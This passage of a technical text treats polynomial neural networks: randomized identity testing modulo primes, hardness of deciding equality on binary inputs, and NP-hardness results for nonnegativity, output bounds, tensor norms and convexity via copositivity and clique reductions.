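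The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the coefficients. The earlier two-layer example, with h₁ = x₁x₂, h₂ = x₁² − x₂² and output 2h₁² + h₂², computes x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. A network that squares each input twice and adds the results computes the same polynomial. At the input (3, 5), the first network gives 2 × 225 + 256 = 706 and the second gives 81 + 625 = 706. If the output weight 2 becomes 3, the first network gives 931 at this input, which proves that the two networks now compute different polynomials. The difference is x₁²x₂², which is zero only when at least one input is zero. If the inputs are drawn at random from S = {0, …, 9}, that happens with probability 0.19, while the lemma's bound is 0.4.

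### Running the test on trained weights

The lemma requires exact arithmetic. Every floating-point weight exactly equals a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/2²⁷. If the networks are run directly on these fractions, the numbers roughly double in length at each layer and could have around 10¹¹ bits after 30 layers.

Working modulo a prime ℓ keeps them short. The remainders 0, …, ℓ − 1 form a field, and if ℓ is odd, dividing by a power of two is possible there. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, describe this standard approach for general arithmetic circuits: take the difference, evaluate it at a random point and compute modulo a random prime. For two networks, the procedure is:

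1. Fix both networks and read their weights as exact fractions.
2. Draw a random 62-bit prime ℓ and convert every weight to its remainder modulo ℓ.
3. Draw each input uniformly from the 2³¹ values 0, …, 2³¹ − 1.
4. Run both networks layer by layer modulo ℓ and compare the outputs.
5. If the outputs differ, report "unequal". Otherwise repeat with new draws, and report "equal" after a chosen number of trials.

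The answer "unequal" is always correct, because equal numbers have equal remainders, but "equal" can be wrong if the inputs happen to be a zero of D. With five bilinear layers, d = 32, so the probability of this error is at most 32/2³¹ = 2⁻²⁶ per trial, or about one in 67 million. Three independent trials reduce the bound to 2⁻⁷⁸.

The test can also err if the prime ℓ divides every coefficient of D. Suppose the hidden layers have 256 units and every weight is a multiple of 2⁻⁴⁰ between −1 and 1. After clearing denominators, the coefficients of D are integers of at most about 3,100 bits, so a nonzero coefficient has at most about 50 prime factors of 62 bits. There are about 5 × 10¹⁶ primes of that size, so the probability of this error is about 10⁻¹⁵. A 32-bit prime would make the arithmetic faster but raise the probability to about one in a million, well above 2⁻²⁶.

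Each trial runs each network once, which takes just under a million multiplications by weights in this example. If the networks have several outputs, the same trial compares all of them. The error bound does not grow, because one unequal output is enough to show that the networks differ.

Each extra layer doubles the degree, so keeping the same error bound requires one more bit per input. If the inputs are drawn from all the remainders modulo a 62-bit prime, the chance of error from the choice of inputs is below 2⁻³¹ even with 30 layers, and the chance from the choice of prime is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The test also works for bilinear attention. Twelve blocks, each with an attention layer of degree 5 and a bilinear layer, have degree at most 10¹² if nothing normalises the activations between them. The chance of drawing a zero of D is still below one in two million.

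These probabilities come from the random draws and hold for any pair of networks fixed before the draws. Someone who knew the inputs in advance could add to one network a nonzero polynomial that is zero at all of them, without changing the test result. For the same reason, a record of agreement at some inputs is not a certificate. A reader who doubts that the inputs were random has to repeat the test with new ones.

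### Why floating-point agreement proves less

Developers often compare two versions of a network by running both on ordinary inputs and checking that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. They need the tolerance because rounding depends on the order of operations, so two networks that compute the same polynomial rarely give identical floating-point outputs. But two different polynomials can agree within the tolerance at most inputs, and the lemma doesn't rule this out because it only limits how often D is exactly zero.

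For example, five bilinear layers can compute the product x₁x₂⋯x₃₂ by multiplying the inputs in pairs. Suppose q equals p plus this product. For inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the product typically has size e⁻³² ≈ 10⁻¹⁴. Only about one random input vector in 3,000 makes it larger than 10⁻⁷, which is roughly the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic. Yet when all the inputs are 1, the two networks differ by 1. With a suitable prime, the exact test detects the difference unless at least one of the 32 randomly drawn inputs is 0, which happens with probability just under 2⁻²⁶.

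The exact test can also be stricter than a developer wants. Multiplying one weight matrix into the next in floating-point arithmetic rounds the results, so the new network usually computes a slightly different polynomial, and the test correctly returns "unequal". Reordering hidden units or scaling by powers of two causes no rounding, barring overflow or underflow. Other rewrites need exact fractions to pass. The verdict "equal" also applies only to the polynomials that the weights define, so the outputs of two equal networks can still differ by rounding errors on a real chip.

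### What an identity test can settle

Many different sets of weights define the same polynomial. In a bilinear layer, one can reorder the hidden units, swap the rows w_a and v_a, or multiply one row by a constant and divide the other by it. One can also symmetrise the layer by storing the matrices Q, or rewrite each product as a difference of two squares. A layer of 256 units has 256! orderings, so two equal networks may have weights that look unrelated. The test can check that code which permutes, merges or symmetrises layers has left the function unchanged. It can also check whether a network computes exactly the formula that a researcher proposes to explain it.

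Some other universal properties are also identities. An output p ignores its first input exactly when p(x₁, x₂, …, x_n) = p(y, x₂, …, x_n) for all values of the n + 1 variables. One can check whether two inputs are interchangeable by comparing p with a copy in which they are swapped.

Restricting the domain to a ball or a full-dimensional box doesn't change whether two polynomials are equal, because a nonzero polynomial can't be zero throughout a region with an interior. A sphere has no interior, and different polynomials can agree on it, as x₁² + x₂² and the constant 1 do on the unit circle. If p and q are homogeneous polynomials of the same degree, equality on a sphere implies equality everywhere. For networks with biases, a test of equality on a sphere has to use random points from the sphere itself.

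For the sphere of radius √n that follows RMSNorm, such points are easy to produce without square roots. The all-ones vector **1** lies on this sphere, and reflecting it in the hyperplane perpendicular to a random vector t gives another point on it:

x = **1** − 2(**1**ᵀt / tᵀt) t.

This works modulo a prime p as long as tᵀt is not zero modulo p. Every coordinate of x is a quadratic form in t divided by tᵀt, so clearing denominators at most doubles the degree, which roughly doubles the error bound.

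An equality test does not measure how far apart two networks are. A pruned, compressed or fine-tuned copy almost always computes a different polynomial from the original, so the first trial will show that they are unequal. The user then wants the largest value of |p − q| on the domain, which is NP-hard to find in general. It is easy to find for one bilinear layer on a sphere, using the eigenvalues of the difference between the two matrices Q.

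### Equality on zeros and ones

Binary inputs make the problem harder, because different polynomials can agree at every allowed input. For example, x₁² and x₁ are equal at 0 and 1. If a polynomial is given in closed form, we can replace every power x_i², x_i³ and so on with x_i and collect terms. The result is multilinear, meaning no variable has a power above 1. Two polynomials agree on {0,1}ⁿ exactly when their multilinear versions have the same coefficients.

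To see why, suppose the difference of the multilinear versions has a nonzero term, and choose one with as few variables as possible. Set its variables to 1 and all others to 0. Every other term contains at least one variable that is now 0, so the difference equals the chosen term's nonzero coefficient. For inputs of plus or minus one, the same method works with x_i² replaced by 1.

The layered computation doesn't list the individual terms, so this method isn't available, and the problem becomes coNP-complete, meaning it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem there. The proof uses a bilinear network with a constant input to evaluate logical formulas. For values of 0 and 1, the product ab means "a and b", 1 − a means "not a", and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) means "a or b". A 3SAT formula is a list of m clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. Two layers evaluate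 all the clauses, and about log₂ m more layers multiply the results. The output is 1 if the input satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

The network therefore equals the zero network on {0,1}ⁿ exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has no solution is coNP-complete. Twelve layers are enough for a thousand clauses. The equality problem is also in coNP, because an input where the networks differ is a short proof that they are not equal. If the outputs at that input are too long to write down, the proof also includes a prime modulo which they differ.

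Random testing fails here because S has only two values, which makes the lemma's bound of d/2 useless for any degree above 1. For example, the product x₁x₂⋯x₃₂ is nonzero at only one of about 4.3 billion binary inputs. Lance Fortnow draws the same contrast in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Deciding whether some input satisfies a circuit with just two levels of AND and OR gates is NP-complete, while a random test quickly decides whether an arithmetic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial.

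The hardness result requires networks whose depth grows with the size of the formula. Fixing the number of layers fixes the degree, so the number of coefficients grows only polynomially with n, and one can, at least in theory, write out the closed form in polynomial time.

### Whether a deterministic test exists

A fast deterministic test would remove the need to trust random draws. One slow method evaluates D on a grid with d + 1 values for each input. This works because a nonzero polynomial of degree d can't be zero at every point of such a grid. For a network with five layers and 784 input pixels, the grid has 33⁷⁸⁴ points. In early November 2026, Chukhin and colleagues wrote that the best known deterministic tests for general circuits take exponential time.

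For low degrees, they give a faster algorithm. For a circuit with s gates and t inputs over a fixed finite field, computing all the coefficients of a degree-d polynomial takes time of order st^d, while their algorithm takes time of order st^(d−1). It evaluates the circuit only at points with at most d − 1 nonzero inputs. If a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is zero at all of these points, each of its terms must be a product of d different inputs. The algorithm detects such polynomials from their first derivatives, which it can compute together in a small multiple of the time needed for one evaluation. With two bilinear layers and 784 inputs, the degree d is 4 and t^(d−1) is 784³, or about 480 million, whereas one random trial runs each network once.

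Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed in 2004 that deterministic identity tests are closely linked to circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that every circuit for some problem must be large. The main example is the permanent of an n × n matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. If the permanent had small arithmetic circuits, an algorithm could guess them and check the guesses with identity tests, since expanding along the first row expresses each permanent in terms of smaller ones. If the tests were also deterministic, the algorithm would solve hard counting problems by guessing and checking, without randomness.

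From this they proved that if identity testing has a deterministic subexponential-time algorithm, then the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, or some problem solvable in nondeterministic exponential time has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Both conclusions were far beyond what anyone could prove, which suggested that such an algorithm would be equally hard to find.

The first of these conclusions is now a theorem. VP is the class of polynomial families with polynomially bounded degree and polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all 0/1 values of some extra variables. Over the rationals, the permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes differ. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*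 reports that Lean has verified both proofs and that P versus NP remains open.

Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's exponent as 5/4 and notes that the best known circuits have size around 2ⁿ. Polynomial networks are arithmetic circuits, so the lower bound applies to them too, and no family of them with polynomially many weights can compute the permanent exactly.

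This removes a reason for pessimism about deterministic tests, because finding such a test would no longer imply a new lower bound through the 2004 theorem. Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the other direction, which turns a hard polynomial into a test. The test computes each input as the value of the hard polynomial on a different subset of a small pool of seed variables, instead of drawing the inputs at random. If a small circuit computed a nonzero D that became zero after this substitution, then factoring polynomials derived from D would produce a small circuit for the hard polynomial, contradicting its hardness. A nonzero D with a small circuit therefore remains nonzero as a polynomial in the seed variables, and evaluating it on a grid of values for those variables is enough to test it.

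The strength of the lower bound determines how many seed variables this needs. To test circuits of size s, the m × m permanent must require circuits larger than some fixed power of s. With Anthropic's bound, this holds once (log m)^(4/3) exceeds a constant times log s, so m = 2^O((log s)^(3/4)). The number of seed variables has the same form, and searching the grid takes time

2^(2^O((log s)^(3/4))).

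For every ε > 0, this is smaller than 2^(s^ε) once s is large enough. The new lower bound therefore gives a deterministic subexponential test for circuits of polynomially bounded degree, but not a polynomial-time one. For a circuit with a million gates, the formula gives about 2⁷⁰⁰ steps even if the hidden constant is 1, so the random test is still the only practical choice.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists another identity-testing result, but it is for noncommutative polynomials, where x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ count as different. A network's inputs are ordinary numbers, which can be multiplied in any order, so two networks could fail a noncommutative test even if they always give the same output.

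## Recognising when a bound or sign question is NP-hard

A few random inputs are enough to tell two polynomial networks apart, but they can't show that an output is never negative. For one bilinear layer without biases, we can check this by computing eigenvalues if the domain is all of space or a sphere, and the problem is hard only on a box. With two layers, it is NP-hard on all three domains. The hard examples are shallow networks with small integer weights.

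### Two bilinear layers can encode copositivity

A symmetric matrix M is copositive if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z with nonnegative entries. Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive, but the converse is false. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere is copositive because zᵀMz = 2z₁z₂, which is nonnegative whenever z₁ and z₂ are, but it is not positive semidefinite because it has eigenvalue −1. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (Ahmadi, 2011) uses these two properties to illustrate how similar problems can differ in difficulty. Testing whether a matrix is positive semidefinite is quick, but testing whether it is copositive is NP-hard.

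Substituting z_i = x_i² removes the sign condition on z. Every nonnegative vector z arises from some real x in this way, so M is copositive exactly when the quartic form

q_M(x) = Σ_ij M_ij x_i² x_j²

is nonnegative for every real x.

Two bilinear layers compute this quartic. The first layer has W = V = I, so its outputs are h_i = x_i². The second has W = I and V = M, so its i-th output is h_i(Mh)_i. Adding these outputs gives hᵀMh = q_M(x). The network has n inputs, n units in each layer and no biases.

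The difficulty comes from the range of the hidden values, not from the size of the polynomial, since the network's closed form has at most n(n+1)/2 coefficients. The first layer outputs only squares, so the second layer never receives a negative number. An eigenvalue test on M also covers hidden vectors with negative entries, which no input can produce, so it can reject a network whose output is never negative.

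Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that deciding whether an integer matrix is *not* copositive is NP-complete. Deciding whether it is copositive is therefore coNP-complete. They started from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers d₁, …, d_n add up to a target d₀. Consider the quadratic

(Σ_j d_j y_j − d₀)² + Σ_j y_j(1 − y_j)

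on the box where each y_j lies between 0 and 1. Neither part can be negative there. The total is zero exactly when every y_j is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to d₀, so minimising a quadratic on this box is NP-hard. With an extra variable for each y_j, Murty and Kabadi turned the problem into a question about copositivity.

A matrix M that is not copositive always has a short refutation, a nonnegative rational vector z with zᵀMz < 0. The 2013 paper *Integer matrices that are not copositive have certificates* bounds the complexity of z by a constant times the matrix's encoding length to the power 3/2. In the network, z lists the hidden values. The inputs √z_i that produce them may be irrational, but rounding them finely enough keeps the output negative. No comparably short proof of copositivity is known for every copositive matrix, and if NP and coNP differ, some copositive matrices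 have no such proof.

### The reduction from independent sets

Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, because a table of reachable totals solves it in about n × d₀ steps. A reduction from subset sum therefore shows hardness only for networks with very large weights. Reducing from a graph problem avoids this limitation, and the argument is short.

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Write α for the size of the largest one. Deciding whether α exceeds a given number k is NP-complete. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with A_ij = 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise, and let J be the all-ones matrix. Then

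t(I + A) − J is copositive exactly when t ≥ α.

Palomba, Slot and colleagues (2025), in *Computational complexity of sum-of-squares bounds for copositive programs*, credit this formulation to Etienne de Klerk and Dmitrii Pasechnik (2002). It follows from a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965: over all nonnegative vectors z whose entries sum to 1, the minimum of

f(z) = zᵀ(I + A)z = Σ_i z_i² + 2 Σ_edges z_i z_j

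is 1/α.

The minimum is at most 1/α because we can put weight 1/α on each vertex of a largest independent set. The edge terms are then zero, and the squares add up to α × 1/α² = 1/α.

For the other direction, take a minimiser z with as few nonzero entries as possible. Suppose an edge joins two vertices i and j that both have positive weight. Moving an amount s of weight from j to i changes f by a linear function of s, because the terms in s² are s² + s² − 2s² = 0. Since s can be positive or negative and z is a minimiser, the slope must be zero. Moving weight until one of the two entries reaches zero therefore gives a minimiser with fewer nonzero entries, which contradicts the choice of z. So the vertices with positive weight form an independent set. If there are m of them, f(z) is the sum of the squares of m numbers that add up to 1, so f(z) ≥ 1/m ≥ 1/α.

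The copositivity statement now follows by scaling. Since zᵀJz = (z₁ + … + z_n)², the matrix t(I + A) − J is copositive exactly when t f(z) ≥ 1 for every nonnegative z whose entries sum to 1. This holds exactly when t/α ≥ 1.

A verifier that could always decide whether a two-layer network is nonnegative could therefore decide whether α ≤ k, by checking the network for M = k(I + A) − J. Every entry of M is k − 1 or −1. The problem remains NP-hard even with numbers this small, which is called strong NP-hardness, so limiting the size or precision of the weights doesn't make it easy. Ahmadi gives another reduction to quartic forms, from a variant of 3SAT in which each clause must have exactly one true literal.

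The same reduction applies to classifiers. Suppose one class has the score k Σ_ij (I + A)_ij x_i² x_j² and another has the score (x₁² + … + x_n²)². Two bilinear layers can compute both scores without negative weights. The first score is at least as high as the second for every input exactly when the graph has no independent set of more than k vertices.

Restricting the input to a sphere or a box around the origin does not make the problem easier. A quartic form satisfies p(sx) = s⁴p(x), so if it is negative anywhere, it is also negative at some point of the unit sphere and at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding layers does not make the problem easier either, because a third layer can multiply the quartic by (x₁² + … + x_n²)², which leaves its sign unchanged everywhere and its value unchanged on the unit sphere.

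### A five-vertex example

The smallest instructive graph is a cycle of five vertices, numbered in order. Any three of its vertices include two neighbours, so α = 2. Write s_i = x_i². The network for t(I + A) − J computes

p_t(x) = (t − 1)(s₁² + … + s₅²) + 2(t − 1)(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) − 2(s₁s₃ + s₂s₄ + s₃s₅ + s₄s₁ + s₅s₂).

At t = 2, every coefficient in the matrix is 1 or −1. Up to the numbering of the inputs, this is the Horn matrix, a standard example in the study of copositivity. Its eigenvalues are 1, 1 + √5 (twice) and 1 − √5 ≈ −1.24 (twice), so it is not positive semidefinite. In fact, t(I + A) − J is not positive semidefinite for any positive t, because I + A has an eigenvalue of about −0.62 whose eigenvectors are orthogonal to the all-ones vector. J maps these eigenvectors to zero, so they are also eigenvectors of t(I + A) − J, with a negative eigenvalue of about −0.62t.

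Even so, p₂ is never negative. The cycle looks the same from every vertex, so we may number the vertices so that s₁ is the largest of the five values. Multiplying out confirms that

p₂(x) = (s₂ + s₃ + s₄ − s₁ − s₅)² + 4s₄s₅ + 4s₂(s₁ − s₄).

The s_i are squares and s₁ ≥ s₄, so no term on the right is negative. The proof is complete, but its formula depends on which input is largest. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) implies that no single sum of squares can replace the five formulas.

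The exact threshold is t = 2. At t = 1.9, the input (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) puts weight on two vertices that are not neighbours. The two squares contribute 0.9 each and the product contributes −2, so the output is −0.2, or −0.05 after scaling the input to length 1. Finding a counterexample is trivial for five vertices, but in a large graph it may require finding a large independent set.

### Cubic outputs on a sphere

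An odd-degree form changes sign when its input does, so no nonzero one is nonnegative everywhere. It still has a maximum on a sphere, but finding that maximum is NP-hard even at degree 3. Yurii Nesterov proved this in a 2003 manuscript, and *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (Lim, 2013) gives a proof with a corrected constant.

The proof uses cliques, which are sets of vertices with an edge between every two of them. A clique is an independent set of the complementary graph, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. Let ω be the size of the largest clique. Applied to the complementary graph, the Motzkin–Straus theorem becomes

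1 − 1/ω = 2 max Σ_edges z_i z_j,

where z again ranges over nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to 1. Now give the network one input u_i for each vertex and one input w_ij for each edge, and consider the cubic form

c(u, w) = Σ_edges u_i u_j w_ij.

Two bilinear layers compute it if a constant input carries w_ij through the first layer.

First let u and w each have length 1. For a fixed u, the best w is proportional to the list of products u_i u_j, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With this w, c² equals Σ_edges u_i² u_j². Substituting z_i = u_i² shows that the largest possible value of c² is ½(1 − 1/ω).

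On a single unit sphere, u and w have to share the total length. If u has squared length β and w has squared length 1 − β, the cubic shrinks by a factor of β√(1 − β). This factor is largest at β = 2/3, where its square is 4/27. Therefore

max c² = (2/27)(1 − 1/ω).

If a graph has at least one edge but no triangles, its largest clique has size ω = 2 and the maximum of c is about 0.192. If the largest clique is a triangle, the maximum is about 0.222. A verifier that could always decide whether c stays below a threshold between two such values could find the size of the largest clique. The thresholds get closer together as cliques grow, with a maximum of 0.2653 for ω = 20 and 0.2656 for ω = 21, so this reduction doesn't settle how well one can approximate the maximum.

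Lasserre (2026) shows in *Benign cubic and quartic forms on the sphere* that a nonzero form of odd degree has the same negative minimum on the sphere and on the full ball. If the form is negative at an interior point, scaling that point out to the sphere makes the value more negative. The ball is convex but the cubic is not, and the problem remains NP-hard.

### Bounding a whole layer is harder than bounding one output

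The largest value of a single output xᵀQx on the unit sphere, with Q symmetric, is the largest eigenvalue of Q, which can be computed efficiently. But many arguments about a network require a bound on the length of a layer's whole output vector, for example to limit how much the next layer can amplify an error. Finding the tightest such bound is NP-hard even for one bilinear layer.

Given a graph, build a layer with one input per vertex and one unit per edge. The unit for the edge between i and j computes x_i x_j, so each row of W and V contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. The squared length of the output is

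‖g(x)‖² = Σ_edges x_i² x_j²,

and its maximum on the unit sphere is again ½(1 − 1/ω). For the five-cycle, which has no triangles, it is ¼. For a triangle it is ⅓, which the input with three equal entries attains. Each unit on its own is easy to bound, since x_i x_j is at most ½ on the unit sphere. The difficulty is in finding how large all the outputs can be at the same input.

A bound on the output vector is also a bound on a tensor norm. A layer's interaction tensor, with entries b_aij, defines the trilinear form

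B(u, x, y) = Σ_aij b_aij u_a x_i y_j.

The largest value of this form on unit vectors u, x and y is the tensor spectral norm. The spectral norm allows x and y to differ, but it equals the largest output of a bilinear layer on unit inputs, even though the layer uses the same x twice. This follows from a theorem Stefan Banach published in 1938, which states that the largest absolute value of a symmetric multilinear form on unit vectors doesn't change if all the vectors have to be equal.

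Only the matrix case of this theorem is needed here. For a fixed output direction u, B(u, x, y) = xᵀQ(u)y for a symmetric matrix Q(u). Its largest value over unit vectors x and y is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q(u), and a unit eigenvector attains the same absolute value with x = y. Maximising over u as well gives

max B(u, x, y) = max |uᵀg(x)| = max ‖g(x)‖.

The spectral norm of the interaction tensor therefore equals the length of the longest output over inputs on the unit sphere. For any fixed direction u, one eigenvalue computation gives the bound, but finding the worst direction is NP-hard. An alternating method computes the best x for the current u, then sets u to the direction of g(x), and repeats. No step lowers the value, but the method can stop below the true maximum.

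*Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) proves hardness for many tensor problems, including computing the spectral norm. Banach's theorem connects this problem to cubic outputs because it shows that the spectral norm of a symmetric three-way tensor is the maximum of its cubic form on the sphere. Computing the norm therefore remains NP-hard under full symmetry.

Their results also cover singular values and eigenvalues. The singular values of a tensor are the values of its trilinear form at stationary points, where no small change to the unit vectors alters the value to first order. The largest is the spectral norm. Under the definition most relevant here, an eigenvector is a nonzero input that a layer with equally many inputs and outputs maps to a multiple of itself, g(x) = λx. Deciding whether a given λ is an eigenvalue is NP-hard even for λ = 0, where the problem is to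 decide whether some nonzero input makes every output zero. This matters if a normalisation follows the layer, because normalising divides by the length of g(x).

Hillar and Lim prove the case λ = 0 by reducing from graph colouring, where the task is to give each vertex one of three colours so that neighbours differ. They represent the colours by the three complex cube roots of 1. For each vertex, there are complex unknowns X and Y, and all the vertices share one real unknown r, with the equations

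XY = r², X² = Yr and Y² = Xr.

If r is not zero, these equations force X³ = r³, so X/r is one of the three colours. If r is zero, X and Y must be zero too. For an edge between vertices with unknowns X and X′, the equation X² + XX′ + X′² = 0 ensures that the colours differ, since equal values would give 3X² = 0. Taking real and imaginary parts turns each complex equation into real quadratic equations, each setting one layer output to zero. A nonzero solution exists exactly when the graph has a valid colouring. For a graph with four vertices and five edges, this gives 35 equations in 35 unknowns, including dummy unknowns added to make the two numbers equal.

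Testing copositivity is in coNP, but the exact complexity of these tensor problems is less clear. Hillar and Lim leave open whether every true eigenvalue claim has a short proof, because an eigenvector's coordinates may take very long to write exactly.

### Which degrees are hard on which domains

The table covers the question "Is p(x) ≤ c for every x in the domain?", where p is given in closed form and the number of inputs can grow. When the domain is all of space, a sign question is the case c = 0, with p replaced by −p if necessary.

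| Degree of p | All space | Sphere | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy: never true | Easy: the maximum depends on the length of the weight vector | Easy: check each input separately |
| 2 | Easy: test whether one matrix is positive semidefinite | Easy: compute an eigenvalue, with a one-dimensional search if there are linear terms | NP-hard, from Max-Cut |
| 3, 5, 7, … | Easy: never true | NP-hard, from cliques | NP-hard, from Max-Cut |
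| 4, 6, 8, … | NP-hard, from copositivity | NP-hard, from copositivity | NP-hard, from copositivity |

The cubic entry in the last column comes from multiplying the Max-Cut quadratic by one extra input between −1 and 1. The quadratic is never negative, so the product has the same maximum on the box. Hardness at higher degrees follows from multiplying a hard cubic or quartic form by an even power of an extra input. This leaves the sign question for quartics unchanged and multiplies the maximum of a cubic on the sphere by a known constant.

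In the table, "NP-hard" covers both a question and its negation. Lim explains that NP-hard and coNP-hard are equivalent under Cook reductions, in which an algorithm may call a solver repeatedly and reverse its answers.

Convexity becomes hard to decide at the same degree as nonnegativity on all of space. Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2010) prove in *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* that deciding whether a quartic is convex is strongly NP-hard.

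### What NP-hardness means for one given network

Ahmadi and colleagues explain that an NP-hardness result concerns algorithms that must answer correctly on every instance. It therefore does not apply to a single network. It also does not apply to a family with a fixed number of inputs, because the reductions need another input for each vertex added to the graph.

For the two-layer networks that encode copositivity, a simple exact method requires a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If M is not copositive, let z minimise zᵀMz over nonnegative vectors of length 1, and keep only the rows and columns of M where z is positive. The positive entries of z form an eigenvector of this smaller matrix, and its eigenvalue is negative. One can therefore decide copositivity by checking every such submatrix for an eigenvector with all entries positive and a negative eigenvalue.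 With n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 1 submatrices, which is 31 for the five-cycle, about a million for 20 inputs, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Many large instances are easy for other reasons. If M has no negative entries or is positive semidefinite, it is copositive, and either condition can be checked quickly. Networks built from graphs are easy when the graph is bipartite, because matching algorithms then find its largest independent set in polynomial time. An accurate approximation may also be feasible when the exact answer is not. For example, the Motzkin–Straus minimum has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which *An alternative proof of a PTAS for fixed-degree polynomial optimization* (2013) obtains by checking a regular grid of points.

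Local search can also succeed on forms from a hard class. Lasserre calls a form benign if each of its local minima on the sphere is also a global minimum, so any method that reaches a local minimum solves the problem. All quadratic forms are benign. Lasserre constructs several families of benign cubics and quartics, and some of the cubics stay benign after any sufficiently small change to their coefficients. The set of benign cubics therefore has positive volume in the space of coefficients, though Lasserre doesn't estimate how common they are. Using local search to certify a network requires a proof that the network's own form is benign. Without one, the lowest value the search finds may be above the true minimum.

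Even recognising a local minimum can be hard. Murty and Kabadi note that the zero input is a local minimum of q_M exactly when M is copositive. The first and second derivatives of q_M are all zero there, so the usual tests don't settle whether it is a local minimum. A local minimum is much easier to recognise at a point x on the sphere where a cubic form f is negative. For generic f, Lasserre's test uses only the gradient and the two smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient must equal 3f(x)x, the smallest eigenvalue must be 6f(x), and the next must be at least 3f(x).

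## Testing whether the polynomial is convex

Local search cannot get stuck above the true minimum of a convex output, because every local minimum of a convex function is global. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points. For a polynomial it is enough that

f(½x + ½y) ≤ ½f(x) + ½f(y) for all x and y.

Checking whether the polynomial is convex is easy for one bilinear layer without biases and NP-hard for two. The usual substitute is to check whether it is sos-convex, which implies convexity, but some convex polynomials are not sos-convex.

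### What a proof of convexity is good for

A convex function lies above each of its tangent planes, so for any point a

f(x) ≥ f(a) + ∇f(a)ᵀ(x − a).

The right-hand side is linear in x, so we can find its minimum over a box with one check per input. If a minimises f over the box, the minimum of the right-hand side is f(a). A proof of convexity and the point a therefore together certify the best possible lower bound. For example, let p(x) = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, with both inputs between 1 and 2. The tangent plane at (1, 1) is 2 + 4(x₁ − 1) + 4(x₂ − 1), so p ≥ 2 on this box.

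Finding a good point a is tractable too. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, starts from a ball that contains a minimiser and repeatedly cuts away a region that cannot contain one. On a bounded domain, the starting ball is obvious. On an unbounded domain, the minimiser may be extremely far away. The nonconvex quartic

(x₁ − x₂²)² + … + (x_{n−1} − x_n²)² + (x_n − 2)²

is zero only at a point where x₁ = 2^(2^(n−1)), which is already 2⁵¹² for ten inputs. Slot, Steurer and Wiedmer (2025), in *Hesse's Redemption*, proved that this cannot happen to convex polynomials. If the second-derivative matrix is positive definite at a single point, the polynomial lies above a bowl-shaped quadratic, which limits how far away the minimiser can be. If there is no such point, the polynomial is linear along some fixed direction, and one can split that direction off. The result is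 the first polynomial-time algorithm that minimises any convex polynomial, to any chosen precision, over a region defined by linear inequalities. Previously, no such algorithm was known even for quartics without constraints. The algorithm takes it for granted that the polynomial is convex.

Convexity does not help with upper bounds, because the bilinear layer that encodes Max-Cut is convex and its maximum over a box is still NP-hard to find. It also gives only limited help with classification margins. The two margins between a pair of classes, f_i − f_j and f_j − f_i, are negatives of each other, so they can both be convex on all of space only if they are linear up to a constant.

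### The test by degree

The Hessian H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of p at x. The polynomial p is convex exactly when yᵀH(x)y ≥ 0 for all x and y.

For degree 2, H is constant. The output xᵀQx of one bilinear layer has H = 2Q, so it is convex exactly when Q is positive semidefinite, which is also exactly when it is nonnegative. A polynomial of odd degree 3 or higher is never convex. Along almost every line, it becomes a one-variable polynomial of the same degree, whose second derivative also has odd degree and is therefore negative somewhere.

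At degree 4, convexity and nonnegativity come apart. Take the earlier network with h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², and let the output weight of h₁² be c instead of 2:

p_c(x) = c h₁² + h₂² = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + (c − 2)x₁²x₂².

This is never negative when c ≥ 0, but it is convex only when 2 ≤ c ≤ 8. At the point (1, 0), the second derivative in the direction (0, 1) is 2(c − 2), which is negative if c < 2. At (1, 1), the second derivative in the direction (1, −1) is 32 − 4c, which is negative if c > 8. At the two ends of the range,

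- for c = 2, yᵀH(x)y = 12(x₁y₁)² + 12(x₂y₂)²;
- for c = 8, yᵀH(x)y = 12(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² + 12(x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)².

Since H depends linearly on c, these two identities also prove convexity for every c in between.

The quartics that encode copositivity cannot be used to prove that convexity is hard to test. At the i-th unit vector, the second derivative of q_M in the direction of input j is 4M_ij, for j ≠ i, so a single negative off-diagonal entry rules out convexity. Every hard instance of copositivity has such an entry. For example, the five-cycle quartic is nonnegative but not convex. *A Sum of Squares Characterization of Perfect Graphs* (2021) reports that quartics in a related family are convex only if the associated graph has no edges.

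### Why convexity is NP-hard for quartics

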